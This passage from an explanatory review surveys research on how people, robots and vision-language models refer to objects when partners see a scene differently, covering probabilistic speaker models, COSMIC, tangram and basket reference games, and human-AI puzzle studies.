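The longer phrase scores higher, although "the mug" would be enough to pick out the mug from everything Dana can see. Without the toaster, the shorter phrase would score higher, at −0.05 against −0.10. With these values, adding "blue" raises the score once the chance of a hidden mug in another colour exceeds 0.05 ÷ 0.69, or about 7%.

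In the model, speakers choose each phrase with a probability proportional to exp(α × U), so they don't always choose the best one. A higher α makes them favour it more strongly. With α = 5, the value Hawkins and colleagues used in their simulations, Dana would say "the blue mug" 69% of the time with the toaster there and 44% without it.

She might also forget about the hidden part of the counter. The model covers this by mixing two scores:

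U(mixed) = wₛ × U + (1 − wₛ) × U(own view)

U(own view) is log L(o | u, C) − cost(u), the score Dana would give a phrase if she considered only what she can see. The weight wₛ runs from 0, when she ignores possible hidden objects, to 1, when she takes full account of them. In this example, the longer phrase scores higher when wₛ is above about 0.24.

The listener has a similar weight, wₗ. If the robot's wₗ is 1, it ignores every mug that Dana can't see, so "the mug" always works and adding "blue" is unnecessary. If wₗ is 0.5 and there is a second mug behind the toaster, the robot responds correctly to "the mug" 75% of the time, and adding "blue" is still worth the effort. At 0.9, the robot is right 95% of the time, and the extra word is no longer worth the effort. Dana doesn't know the robot's weight, so in the model she averages over the possible values.

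Each partner then chooses their own weight on perspective-taking, w, to maximise the expected chance of success minus β × w, where β sets the penalty for effort. When β is 0, full perspective-taking is best. At β = 0.1, the simulated speaker did best with a weight of 0.33 and the simulated listener with 0.55.

### What happened when people tried it

Hawkins and colleagues first tested whether speakers add words to guard against objects they can't see. In their final sample of 83 online pairs, one partner typed descriptions of coloured, textured shapes in a grid for the other to click on. In some trials, curtains hid two cells from the speaker. When the target was the only visible object of its shape, speakers used 1.25 more words on average with curtains than without. Without curtains, a visible object of the same shape added only 0.56 words.

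The result strongly supports the first part of the model, but the experiment did not support partial weighting. The speakers' behaviour fitted a weight close to 1, perhaps because the task was too easy for effort to matter.

The second experiment used the harder materials from a 2003 study by Keysar and others. In one arrangement, both partners could see a cassette tape, but only the listener could see a roll of tape. Some directors had to send the original scripted instructions, such as "the tape", while others could write what they liked. Across 116 pairs, listeners moved the object hidden from the director in 51% of critical trials with scripted instructions and in 20% with unscripted ones.

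Independent judges rated how well each phrase fitted the two objects. The scripted phrases fitted the hidden object at least as well as the intended one, whereas the directors' own phrases fitted the intended object much better. Earlier experiments may therefore have made listeners look more self-centred than they are in ordinary conversation, where speakers help them more. But extra words did not always help, because in one arrangement the two objects were brushes so similar that almost any added detail fitted both.

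Errors also fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. Hawkins and colleagues take this as a sign that listeners put in more effort once they learn that their partner is putting in less. Practice could produce the same trend, especially since the pairs were told about each mistake and had to try again.

Perspective-taking may require much less effort from a robot than from a person. If the robot has a good map of the kitchen, it can calculate what the toaster hides from Dana without tiring, so it makes sense for the robot to do most of the perspective-taking. However, its calculation will be wrong if it has misjudged where she is standing.

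### Robots that calculated each other's view

Steels and Loetzsch (2008), in *Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language*, tested how much such calculations help when they are imperfect. Two robot dogs watched a person roll a ball, and one then described the movement to the other. The robots started with no words or spatial categories. Over series of 5,000 such games, they invented both and adjusted them according to which had worked before.

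When Steels and Loetzsch had both robots use the same camera image, about 90% of games succeeded. When each robot used its own camera and ignored the other's position, fewer than 10% did. They then had each robot estimate where the other was and calculate how the scene would look from there. The estimates were often slightly off, but the success rate returned to about 90%. The hearer checked whether a description made sense from either robot's viewpoint.

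In a further experiment, the robots could also invent words for the viewpoint. One robot's phrase "fupowi votozu" meant roughly "ends on the right, from my side". Such words greatly reduced the extra viewpoint calculations the hearer had to make, but they did not raise the success rate. The rate was a little lower at first because the robots had more words to learn.

The robots had an easier task than Dana's robot in one respect, because the hearer already knew that the description was about the ball's latest movement. It only had to check that the description fitted that movement and distinguished it from earlier ones. Dana's robot has to work out which mug she means. "The mug to the left of the radio" makes sense from both sides of the counter but refers to a different mug from each, so the robot can't identify the right one by trying both viewpoints. In her kitchen, naming the viewpoint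 could prevent mistakes as well as save effort.

The game was also lenient, because the hearer only had to find a meaning that fitted, even if the speaker had meant something else. In one game, the speaker meant that the ball moved rightward and the hearer understood that it ended on the right. Both meanings were true, so neither robot had reason to notice the difference.

### What an agent can say instead of "left"

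The simplest remedy is to name the viewpoint. "The mug on your left" is as short as "the mug on the left", and Dana doesn't have to guess whose left is meant or mentally rotate the scene. But the robot has to know which way she is facing, and if she is walking around, the phrase may be wrong by the time she acts on it.

Using a landmark avoids that problem. "The mug nearest the window" stays true wherever Dana stands, and "the mug next to the sink" does not even require her to work out a direction. But the two also have to agree on which landmark is meant. If the robot says "next to the toaster" and there is a second toaster that only Dana can see, she has to work out which toaster it means. The best landmarks are large, fixed and in plain view of both partners.

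The robot can also avoid spatial words and say "the chipped mug" or "the blue one". This works well when the objects differ in a way that both the robot and Dana can see, but it can't distinguish two identical mugs. The robot should allow for mugs it can't see, since a description that fits only one mug in its camera image may fit two in Dana's view. An extra detail is worth adding if it is likely to tell the mugs apart.

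The same options help when Dana is the one who says "left". If both readings lead to the same mug, the robot can pick it up. If they lead to different mugs, it can ask "The one by the window?", which shows her how it has understood the request without repeating "left".

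## How well do AI models refer across different views of the same scene?

A robot that decides to say "the mug nearest the window" can still get the phrase wrong, because it has to describe the relation correctly and judge how the scene looks to Dana. Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024) tested this in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* with vision-language models, which take images and text as input.

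A speaker and a listener stood at different points in a 3D scan of a real room that contained three identical balls. The speaker's image showed the target ball in blue and a human figure where the listener stood. The listener's image showed all three balls in red, so the speaker had to describe where the target was. The listener picked a ball without asking any questions first, so the game covers only the opening proposal in the cycle that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs described.

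People wrote 2,970 descriptions of 1,485 scenes, and three other people tried to follow each one. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

| Speaker | Listener | Correct ball |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 87.6% |
| Person | Ferret, the best of the five listening models | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | Person | 64.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Person | 55.7% |

People more often described the ball from the listener's side ("on your left") or from their own ("closest to me"), whereas the models mostly related it to other objects in the room. Tang and colleagues think relying on other objects hurt the models' performance, noting that only 61.2% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of this kind succeeded. But that is higher than LLaVA-1.5's overall success rate, so the choice of landmarks may have mattered less than errors in describing them.

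The models may also have had trouble working out how the scene looked to the listener. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 103 models how a string of characters would look to someone on the opposite side of it. Most did worse than chance, and about three-quarters of the errors reproduced the camera's view. When the two skills were tested separately, the models were good at reasoning about other minds and better than chance at mental rotation, but they failed when they had to combine them.

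### Learning from the ball the listener picks

Tang and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5, the weaker of their two speakers, on listeners' choices. The model described one ball in each of 200 scenes, and three people guessed which ball each description meant. A wrong guess suggests that the description fits the chosen ball better than the intended one. If the robot says "the mug by the toaster" and Dana reaches for the white mug, the robot can learn to use that phrase for the white mug.

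The most successful training method used this reward after a wrong guess:

reward = P(description | ball the listener chose) − P(description | ball the speaker meant)

Each P is the probability that the model would produce the description for that ball. A correct guess earned a reward of 1.

Training raised success with human listeners from 58.9% to 69.3%, compared with 67.1% for GPT-4o and 90.6% for human speakers. The average description shrank from 61 tokens (words or parts of words) to 16, about the length of a human one, although the training used no human descriptions. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the share of descriptions that referred to the listener's perspective rose from 3.2% to 20.6%.

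Learning from wrong guesses seems to have contributed to the improvement. On a smaller set of scenes, the full method reached 69.2%, while a version that learned only from correct guesses reached 65.6%. When another copy of LLaVA-1.5 replaced the human listeners during training, the full method still reached 66.7%, so a model can provide some of this feedback more cheaply.

A listener's final choice shows whether a description worked, but not which words helped. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a second model to predict where a person would look after each word, and used its predictions to reward the speaker model. Success with human listeners rose from 75.2% to 80.0%, while descriptions shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0. Speakers trained without the gaze predictions reached up to 86%, but used as many as 24.4 words. The speaker and listener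 saw the same picture, so the study doesn't show whether such short descriptions would work when the two have different views of a scene.

### Two models talk about a room

In *Communicating about Space*, Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues (2026) let two agents talk about a room they both see. Their test, COSMIC, came out in March 2026 and has 1,250 questions about computer-generated rooms. The agents look at the same room from fixed positions with partly overlapping views. The Answerer is given a question, while the Helper has only its own view and the conversation. They can exchange up to ten rounds of messages before the Answerer chooses an answer.

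| Task | Example | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor recognition | Which of these four objects can both of you see? | 25% |
| Global counting | How many shelves are in the room? | 25% |
| Relative distance | Which of these objects is closest to the white desk? | 25% |
| Relative direction | In which direction from you is the desk that only your partner can see? | 25% |
| Cognitive mapping | Is this top-down map of the room correct? | 50% |

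In every model pair, both agents were copies of the same model. Pairs of university students answered 250 of the questions under the same rules. No person was paired with a model, so COSMIC doesn't show how well the two would do together.

The students got 95% of the questions right, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro with extra reasoning switched on, got 72%. On the full test, it scored 92% at finding an object that both agents could see but only 46% at working out a direction. On the maps, even the strongest models scored close to the 50% they would get by guessing, while the students got 94%.

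Extra reasoning helped with some tasks. When Sikarwar and colleagues let GPT-5.2 reason before each message, its score rose from 64% to 77% on shared objects and from 58% to 74% on distances. Gemini 3 Flash improved by about ten points on each. Neither model got better at directions or maps, and the effect on counting was inconsistent. The researchers conclude that further reasoning in words doesn't help because the models lack the geometric understanding these tasks need.

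They also read 150 of Gemini 3 Pro's failed conversations. About 46% of the errors were about which object was which. Either a description fitted several objects, or the agents treated two objects as one or one object as two. About a third were geometric errors, such as swapping left and right, and the remaining 20% were perceptual errors. An early mix-up could spoil the rest of the conversation because the agents had only each other's words to go on.

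The students also talked more efficiently, using about 200 words per conversation while the models averaged 438. They mentioned many objects in the first turn and then concentrated on a few, whereas the Gemini models kept bringing up new ones. When a conversation went wrong, the students recovered in 79% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 28%. That comparison is partly circular, because the model that judged the conversations knew the correct answers, and a pair counted as recovered only if it corrected its reasoning before answering.

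To measure how much having to talk lowers scores, Sikarwar and colleagues gave a single model both images. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.4% this way and 68.1% when two copies had to talk. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, dropped from 64.6% to 52.6%. Having to talk explains only part of the gap between models and people, since the students did better with one image each than Gemini 3 Flash did with both.

### A smaller cost for words

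Eight months later, Chaudhuri and Ghosh (2026), in *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, reported that passing views through words loses much less than COSMIC suggests. Two to six speakers each see one view of a scene. They know the question but not the answer options, and each is told to write one message of at most 60 words without seeing the others'. A listener then reads all the messages and picks an answer without seeing any image, so apart from guesswork and general knowledge, it depends on what the speakers tell it.

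The speakers and the listener are copies of the same model. For comparison, Chaudhuri and Ghosh gave one copy every view at once. The difference between the two scores is how much performance drops when the copies have to communicate in words.

They took 10,007 questions from six existing collections, covering indoor scenes, robot workspaces and city streets among others. Some of these questions need no communication, because a model may be able to guess the answer from the wording or find it in a single view. To identify these, they had a larger model try each question with no image and then with one view at a time. The main results exclude questions the larger model could answer without an image, but keep those it could answer from one view.

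Two larger models, one from the Qwen family and one from the InternVL family, each sorted the questions, and they put only 60.9% of them in the same group. Whether a question "needs several views" therefore depends partly on which model sorts it.

Five open models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters, were tested on both sets of questions. In eight of the ten comparisons, the model scored less than four points lower with messages than with the images, and in another it scored slightly higher. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, which fell from 38.7% to 28.7% on the questions that the larger Qwen model had sorted, but by only 2.2 points on the other set.

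Even models that saw every view scored only 29% to 39% on questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%. Models that relied on messages scored 27% to 32%. Scores were already so low with all the images that they had little room to fall when words replaced them.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Sikarwar and colleagues | Chaudhuri and Ghosh |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Two | Two to six |
| Messages | A conversation of up to ten rounds | One message from each speaker |
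| Who answers | An agent with one of the views | A listener with no view |
| Models in the comparison | Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 3 Flash | Five smaller open models |
| Score with every view | 65% and 78% | 29% to 39% |
| Cost of words | 12 and 10 points | Under 4 points in nine of ten comparisons |

The low scores could explain much of the difference. Across the ten comparisons of Chaudhuri and Ghosh, models averaged 32.7% with every view and 29.9% with messages. If guessing gets 25%, models with every view beat guessing by 7.7 points, and they lost 2.8 of those points, or more than a third, with messages. In COSMIC, guessing gets 30% overall. By the same calculation, Qwen3-VL-32B also lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, and Gemini 3 Flash lost about a fifth. The comparison is rough because not all the questions in the later study had four options, but it suggests that using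 words may have reduced the models' advantage over guessing by a similar proportion in both studies.

The form of communication may also matter. Conversation lets agents correct mistakes but also build on them, and COSMIC's models rarely recovered from theirs. Chaudhuri and Ghosh tried 27 other ways of organising the exchange without further training. Four rounds of messages scored 28.2%, slightly below the 29.1% for a single round. Letting each speaker ask another one question raised the score to 31.2%. The differences are small, but they suggest that a specific question is more useful than further description.

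The later study found a smaller loss in performance, but its listener's blindness can't explain the difference. COSMIC's Answerer could see part of the room, so it should have depended less on words than a blind listener. To distinguish between the remaining explanations, researchers would have to run both kinds of exchange with the same models and questions.

### One church and how many tennis courts?

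An example from Chaudhuri and Ghosh shows what can go wrong even when the listener knows what to look out for. Five speakers each had an aerial view of the same part of a city. The question was how many tennis courts there were in total, and the correct answer was two.

| Speaker | Tennis courts in the message | Church in the message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Not among the reports the listener matched |
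| 2 | None | Not among the reports the listener matched |
| 3 | One, bright blue, upper right | Has a steeple |
| 4 | One, red, upper left | Has a green spire |
| 5 | Two, green, next to a large brick building | Has a teal spire |

The listener reasoned that it should avoid counting anything twice. It decided that the three churches were the same church and attributed the difference in colour to the viewpoint. It then counted the blue court, the red court and the two green courts as four different courts. It gave this answer with full confidence in repeated runs.

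The messages don't show which reports are about the same object. "Upper right" and "upper left" can't settle this because they describe positions in two different pictures. The listener may have treated the reported churches as one because a neighbourhood probably has only one central church with a spire, but it can easily have several tennis courts.

For two views, the arithmetic is:

total = number in view A + number in view B − number in both

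Each speaker can count the objects in its own view but cannot tell from that view alone how many of them the other has also counted. Here, reports of one, one and two courts are consistent with any total from two to four.

Chaudhuri and Ghosh's claim that every message was accurate, and that perception was therefore not at fault, is doubtful. By their account, both courts were visible from three of the viewpoints, yet two of the speakers mentioned only one. It is also surprising that the same courts should look blue, red and green. Better perception might have made the reports easier to match, but two accurate reports of "two green courts" would still not establish whether there were two courts or four.

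The speakers need a way to identify an object that works from every view. They could relate it to something the others are likely to recognise, as in "the courts between the church and the brick building", or place it on a shared map. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to combine several views into a top-down map in which each object has a single location. Two reports that give the same location on the map are then taken to refer to the same object. But agents that communicate only in words would first have to agree on where each of them is standing.

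The matching problem remains even when one model sees all the images. Redmond, Tito Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *MaRiO*, gave 23 models the views of two or three agents, without telling them where the agents were. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models at 55.7%, while people scored 73.2%. Nearly all the models did worse with three views than with two. A few landmarks visible in several views improved accuracy, but it fell again in cluttered scenes, where there were more possible matches.

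### Credit for a speaker's own message

Chaudhuri and Ghosh also trained speakers to write more useful messages. The listener stayed as it was, and the speakers earned a reward equal to the probability it gave to the correct answer. In the simplest version, every speaker got the same credit, including any whose message had contributed nothing. Another version adjusted the credit by removing each message in turn:

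credit for speaker i = team credit + λ × (R − R₋ᵢ) / σ

- Team credit measures how well this set of messages did compared with other sets for the same question.
- R is the reward with all the messages, and R₋ᵢ is the reward without speaker i's message.
- λ sets how much the individual adjustment counts, and σ puts the differences on a common scale.

Suppose the listener gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 after reading three messages. Without the first message, the probability falls to 0.3. Without the second it stays at 0.6, and without the third it rises to 0.7. The first speaker then gets extra credit, the second gets no adjustment, and the third loses some credit because its message misled the listener.

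| Qwen3-VL-8B | Correct answers | Words per message |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, no training | 28.7% | 43.5 |
| Messages, same credit for every speaker | 34.7% | 48.6 |
| Messages, credit adjusted for each speaker | 35.2% | 108.0 |
| One model with every view, no training | 38.7% | None |

Training recovered more than half of the gap, but crediting each speaker separately added only half a point, and speakers trained that way wrote far more than the 60 words allowed. When Chaudhuri and Ghosh repeated the training with InternVL3.5-8B, equal credit gave the best result. So there is little evidence so far that separate credit works better. The comparison with the model that saw every view is also uneven, because that model was not trained on these questions.

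The choice of training questions mattered more. When the researchers added questions that a model could answer without an image, the average message shrank to 29 words and accuracy fell to 27.2%, slightly below the untrained score. The speakers could earn rewards on the added questions without describing anything useful, and they also left out useful descriptions on questions where the listener needed them.

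Chaudhuri and Ghosh believe that much more improvement is possible. They sampled eight sets of messages for each question and kept the set for which the listener assigned the highest probability to the correct answer. This raised accuracy to 58.9%. But using the correct answer to choose the best attempt makes any system look better than it is. Eight random guesses at a question with four options would include the correct answer 90% of the time.

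### What newer models change

Newer models are much better at combining views when they can see all the images. *Space-X* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports results on MMSI, one of the six collections that Chaudhuri and Ghosh drew on. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 31%, compared with 72% for GPT-6 Astra and 74% for Gemini 4 Argon. The two stronger models' scores could fall much further when words replace images, so testing those models would better measure how much accuracy is lost.

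AI models have also improved at some kinds of perspective-taking. On questions about where something is from another person's viewpoint, Qwen3-VL-8B gets 40%, GPT-6 Astra 89% and Gemini 4 Argon 92%. But on questions about which way an object faces from that viewpoint, both newer models score below 45%, slightly worse than Qwen3-VL-8B.

This weakness seems fixable. Zhang and colleagues built a system that gives a model tools to measure a scene and has it establish the observer's position and orientation before working out a direction. With this system, GPT-6 Astra's score on the second kind of question rose from 45% to 97%. Like the robot dogs of Steels and Loetzsch, the model does better when it explicitly calculates the other viewpoint.

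In all of these tests, one model sees every image and has no partner to talk to. Tests of conversation have used older models. *PARLEY* (2026), a set of cooperative puzzles from November, ran 400 conversations between agents with different information, but both agents were always GPT-4o. COSMIC's two strongest models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, are also no longer current. Being better at geometry should help newer models with COSMIC's directions and maps, but it would help less with the tennis courts, where the listener had no image to measure and the speakers had not said where they were looking from.

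## What happens when people and models play reference games together?

When a model plays with a copy of itself, its partner sees and describes things much as it does. Dana's robot has to work with Dana, so good results in these games may not carry over to her kitchen.

Before today's large models existed, researchers were already pairing people with AI systems in a game called OneCommon. *A Natural Language Corpus of Common Grounding under Continuous and Partially-Observable Context* (Udagawa and Aizawa, 2019) introduced the game, in which two players see different but overlapping parts of a board of grey dots. Each player sees seven dots, and their partner can see four to six of them, but neither player knows which ones are shared. They chat until each has picked a dot, and they win if they pick the same one. The dots vary smoothly in size, shade and position, so "the big dark one" may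 fit several dots, or one that only one player can see.

Fried, Chiu and Klein (2021), in *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue*, ran the first games of OneCommon between people and AI systems, on boards with only four shared dots. Their system won about 50% more often with people than an earlier system did, and about as often as untrained people won with each other. But both systems did worse with people than with copies of themselves. Before sending a description, the new system checked whether it could work out the right dots from the words. It could check only against its own view, so a description that passed could still be useless to its partner. A later system, described in *Symbolic Planning and Code Generation for Grounded Dialogue* (2023), used GPT-4 to interpret the partner's messages and kept an explicit estimate of which dots the two players shared.

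### Twelve baskets and four kinds of pair

A game of OneCommon ends once the players have chosen a dot, which leaves little time to build up names. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had partners refer to the same things repeatedly in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (LVLMs are large vision-language models). The researchers adapted Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's tangram task, using pictures of 12 baskets that have no obvious names. The director saw the baskets in a target order, and the matcher had to find them among 18 and put them in the same order. The partners could type as much as they liked. They played four rounds in the same roles, with the same baskets in a new order each time, and saw their score after each round.

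The AI partner was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off so it would reply quickly. Its instructions included advice on conversation, such as being concise but informative and asking when a description fitted several baskets. People knew their partner would be either a person or an AI, but not which.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Correct baskets in round 1 | Average change per round | Effort |
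|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | Fewer words and turns each round |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | Three times the words of human pairs at first, with no reduction |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | Twice the words of human pairs at first, with no clear reduction |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | No clear change | By far the most words and turns |

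Human pairs got over 90% of the baskets right by the fourth round. When the model directed a person, accuracy trended down by about 46 points between the first round and the last. These pairs started slightly ahead of the human pairs, so people could evidently understand the model's first descriptions.

When the roles were swapped, human directors kept accuracy from collapsing, but only through long exchanges with the AI matcher, and they were about as inaccurate at the end as at the start. Dana might have this problem when she asks the robot for something, and the collapse in accuracy when she follows its directions.

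### What went wrong in the conversations

In the human pairs, names developed much as they had with tangrams. One pair considered several descriptions of a basket before settling on "scary rodent" in the third round, and the matcher supplied some of the words. Another director referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which only their partner would understand.

GPT-5.2 put its descriptions into long turns, while people often gave theirs in instalments. As a matcher, it typically accepted a description by repeating it in full, whereas a person would type "done" or "got it". The instructions had encouraged it to confirm, but it did so whether or not there was any doubt. In some sessions it ended every turn with a confirmation question.

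These habits slowed the game, but others caused errors. As a director, the model sometimes added new details to a description that had already worked, or described the wrong basket. In later rounds it occasionally went through the baskets in the wrong order. One human matcher worked hard in the first two rounds to tell two similar baskets apart, and placed the right one both times. In the third round, the model described the wrong basket. In the fourth, it described a basket that the person had already placed. When the person pointed this out, the model replied "got it" and told them to move that basket to the current position, which caused another error.

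People tried to adapt to their AI partners. One human director took up the AI matcher's phrase "little feet" for a basket, but the matcher kept bringing back other details from earlier rounds. Some human matchers asked clarifying questions at first but later gave up, apparently because they had concluded that their partner couldn't help. Human matchers later rated how much the collaboration had improved at 4.9 out of 5 with human directors and 2.1 with AI directors.

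The accuracy score combines failures to keep the baskets in order with failures to describe them clearly. If the director skips a basket, a matcher who understands every description will still put baskets in the wrong positions. Zeng and colleagues blame both the wrong order and the changing descriptions for the collapse in accuracy, but they don't say how much each contributed, which matters because the two problems need different remedies.

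### A few runs with other settings

Zeng and colleagues also tried other settings with pairs of models. They ran each at most twice:

| Pair | Correct baskets in round 1 | Correct baskets in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5.2, main experiment | 92% | 77% |
| The same, with simpler instructions | 100% | 75% |
| The same, with low reasoning | 100% | 92% |
| The same, with medium reasoning | 92% | 92% |
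| The same, with high reasoning | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in either role | 92% and 83% | 50% and 50% |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in either role | 25% and 33% | 8% and 63% |

They conclude that reasoning did not help the models build common ground, because accuracy did not rise steadily. That test seems too strict for pairs that started at 92% or 100%, since one basket is worth eight points. With reasoning, the pairs made at most one error in the last round, so the decline may have largely disappeared. But the pairs stayed wordy. In the fourth round, they used about 1,100 words with low reasoning and about 1,800 with high reasoning, compared with about 1,400 in the main experiment.

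The pairs of different models did much worse than most pairs of copies. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that an AI partner is not necessarily easier for a model to work with than a person.

### Pairs of models that did learn

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in AI pairs. Partners saw the same ten tangrams and played 50 rounds, five for each figure. The director described a figure, the matcher picked one without replying, and both then saw whether the choice was right. They swapped roles after every round. The model, GPT-5 with low reasoning, received the same instructions as the human players, plus directions for formatting its answers.

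| Pair | Correct, first ten rounds | Correct, last ten rounds | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 at the end |

The title uses "conventions" for the names that emerged, but each belonged to one pair, so they are conceptual pacts. The AI pairs settled on descriptions that worked but hardly shortened them. The mixed pairs improved too, but they finished well below the human pairs' starting level.

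People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. In human pairs, 68% of the descriptions relied on a likeness, such as "the ice skater". In AI pairs only 5% did, and the rest described shapes and angles or combined the two approaches. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a short name that the model did not adopt.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told the model to describe things by what they resembled, to keep descriptions very short and to shorten them as the game went on. They adjusted this "humanlike" prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions were similar to people's. A description that started as "leaping dancer" plus a list of body parts could be just "leaping dancer" by the end of the game.

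With this prompt, mixed pairs sent messages about as short as those of human pairs, and 59% of the people thought their partner was human, up from 12%. Mixed pairs became slightly more accurate, but they were still far less accurate than human pairs and reused fewer of each other's words. Two copies of GPT-5 given the same prompt were brief and accurate. The prompt may have suited them better partly because the researchers had tuned it on games between copies. Those games can test whether another GPT-5 understands a short name, but not whether a person will.

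### Why did AI pairs fail in one study and succeed in the other?

The two experiments differed in so many ways that researchers from both teams ran a third to reconcile them. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) used the baskets again and had pairs of models play 40 sessions of five rounds. Half the sessions used instructions like those of the first basket study, which asked for concise but informative messages. The other half used blunt instructions modelled on the humanlike prompt, including "SERIOUSLY-in later rounds just 1-2 words".

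| | Zeng and colleagues, first basket study | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues, second basket study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 |
| Objects | 12 baskets among 18 | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets among 18 |
| Roles | Fixed | Swapped every round | Fixed |
| Feedback | After every 12 baskets | After every choice | After every 12 baskets |
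| Matcher's reply | Free chat | A choice only | Free chat |
| Images from earlier rounds | Not kept | Kept | Kept |
| Accuracy of AI pairs | Fell from 92% to 77% | Rose from 56% to 99% | High with both prompts |

The blunt prompt cut total words by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 used fewer than three words per basket, such as "tall cylinder", and got 97.5% right. GPT-5.2 got 92.5% right. With the milder prompt, both models kept writing long descriptions.

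The researchers conclude that the earlier studies disagreed because of the prompt, not the task or the model version. The prompt does explain how long the descriptions were, but not how accurate the pairs were, because AI pairs with the milder prompt were also accurate, as were the tangram pairs before anyone told them to be brief.

The third experiment rules out some explanations for the falling accuracy. AI pairs did well with baskets, so the tangrams were not essential. They also did well with fixed roles and with feedback only at the end of each round. GPT-5.2 itself did well, so the model version can't be the reason either. The reasoning setting may still be a factor, because the decline seemed to disappear in a few runs.

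The first basket study gave the model the text of earlier rounds but not their pictures, because a person could no longer see them either. But a person can remember a picture, while a model without the image has only the words "dark round basket" and no record of what they described. The second basket study put each earlier round's image back beside its transcript, as Jones and colleagues had done.

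The instructions changed as well. In the first study, they told the model that feedback from previous rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", although the same baskets returned every round. This may have discouraged it from reusing names that had worked. In the second study, the matcher's instructions explained that the same baskets recurred in new orders. The matcher also got a clearer picture of its own choices and a record of how its earlier choices had turned out. The second study made all these changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

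Keeping the images may not be enough. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran another tangram game with 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents, which had high reasoning, swapped roles, got feedback and kept every message and image. The agents found the right figure in 95% of rounds, but their errors became more common as the game went on, and their descriptions did not get reliably shorter. Sessions averaged only 20 rounds, and each figure came up less than twice on average. The agents therefore had little chance to build up names, which could explain why they didn't improve, but not why they got worse. *TRACE* (2026) cites a study in which Zhao and Conwell had five vision-language models play with tangrams. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while the AI pairs formed no comparable names.

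AI pairs may succeed without agreeing on names as people do. Wang and colleagues found that agents shared about as much wording with agents they had never played with as with their partners, whereas people shared far more with their partners. The agents' long turns make some overlap almost inevitable, but common training could also lead two copies to the same words. Common training alone can't explain the results of Jones and colleagues, whose AI pairs got only 56% right at first and needed the history of the game to improve. But if a director repeats a description almost word for word, the matcher can find those words in the transcript and pick the figure that the feedback linked to them. This would make copies of a model highly accurate with each other, but it would help much less with a person who says "the skater" one time and "ballet guy" the next.

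### A puzzle with and without a shared view

In both games people played with the models, both partners, or at least the matcher, knew the set of objects well. Poelitz and colleagues gave people and a model a puzzle in which each partner lacked something the other had. The Helper saw a target pattern of four pieces, and the Worker saw 24 similar-looking pieces but not the pattern. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a snapshot of the Worker's board after each message. Forty people each played a practice puzzle and then four more with GPT-4.1, half of them as Helper and half as Worker.

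Pairs completed more puzzles correctly when the Helper could see the board, which matches the earlier findings of Gergle, Kraut and Fussell with human pairs. They did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition, even though the same pieces reappeared. Unlike the human pairs, they did not talk more when the Helper could not see the board, and they asked for clarification and corrected mistakes less often in that condition.

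The transcripts suggest why people stopped trying. After placing a piece, a human Worker asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next instruction. It could have asked the Worker to describe the piece, as a person on the telephone might. In another session, a human Helper told the model to rotate a cream piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed the same piece in the original orientation, and the Helper had to repeat the correction.

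A person who can't see the board may also not notice a mistake. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed recorded turns from these sessions to 210 people and asked what they would do next as the Helper. People who saw only the model's original messages would have accepted 79% of its correct placements and 78% of its wrong ones. Those messages often just repeated the Helper's own words, so they didn't show which piece the model had chosen. People would have accepted 57% of the wrong placements when the message also described the chosen piece, and 30% when they could see the board, though seeing the board also made them more suspicious of correct placements.

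Some human Helpers got round the problem by referring to pieces by number, as in "put ID0 on 0,0". The software that let GPT-4.1 move pieces had given each one a number, and the Helpers picked these up from the model's messages. Each number refers to exactly one piece, whatever either partner can see. Dana and her robot had no such label for "the mug on the left".

But the numbers were awkward for people, who had to remember them or look them up in the chat. The numbers also saved little reading, because the model kept adding full descriptions. People did most of the adapting. Most of the phrases they used for the pieces also appeared in the model's messages, while most of the model's phrases were its own.

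### What makes mixed pairs difficult?

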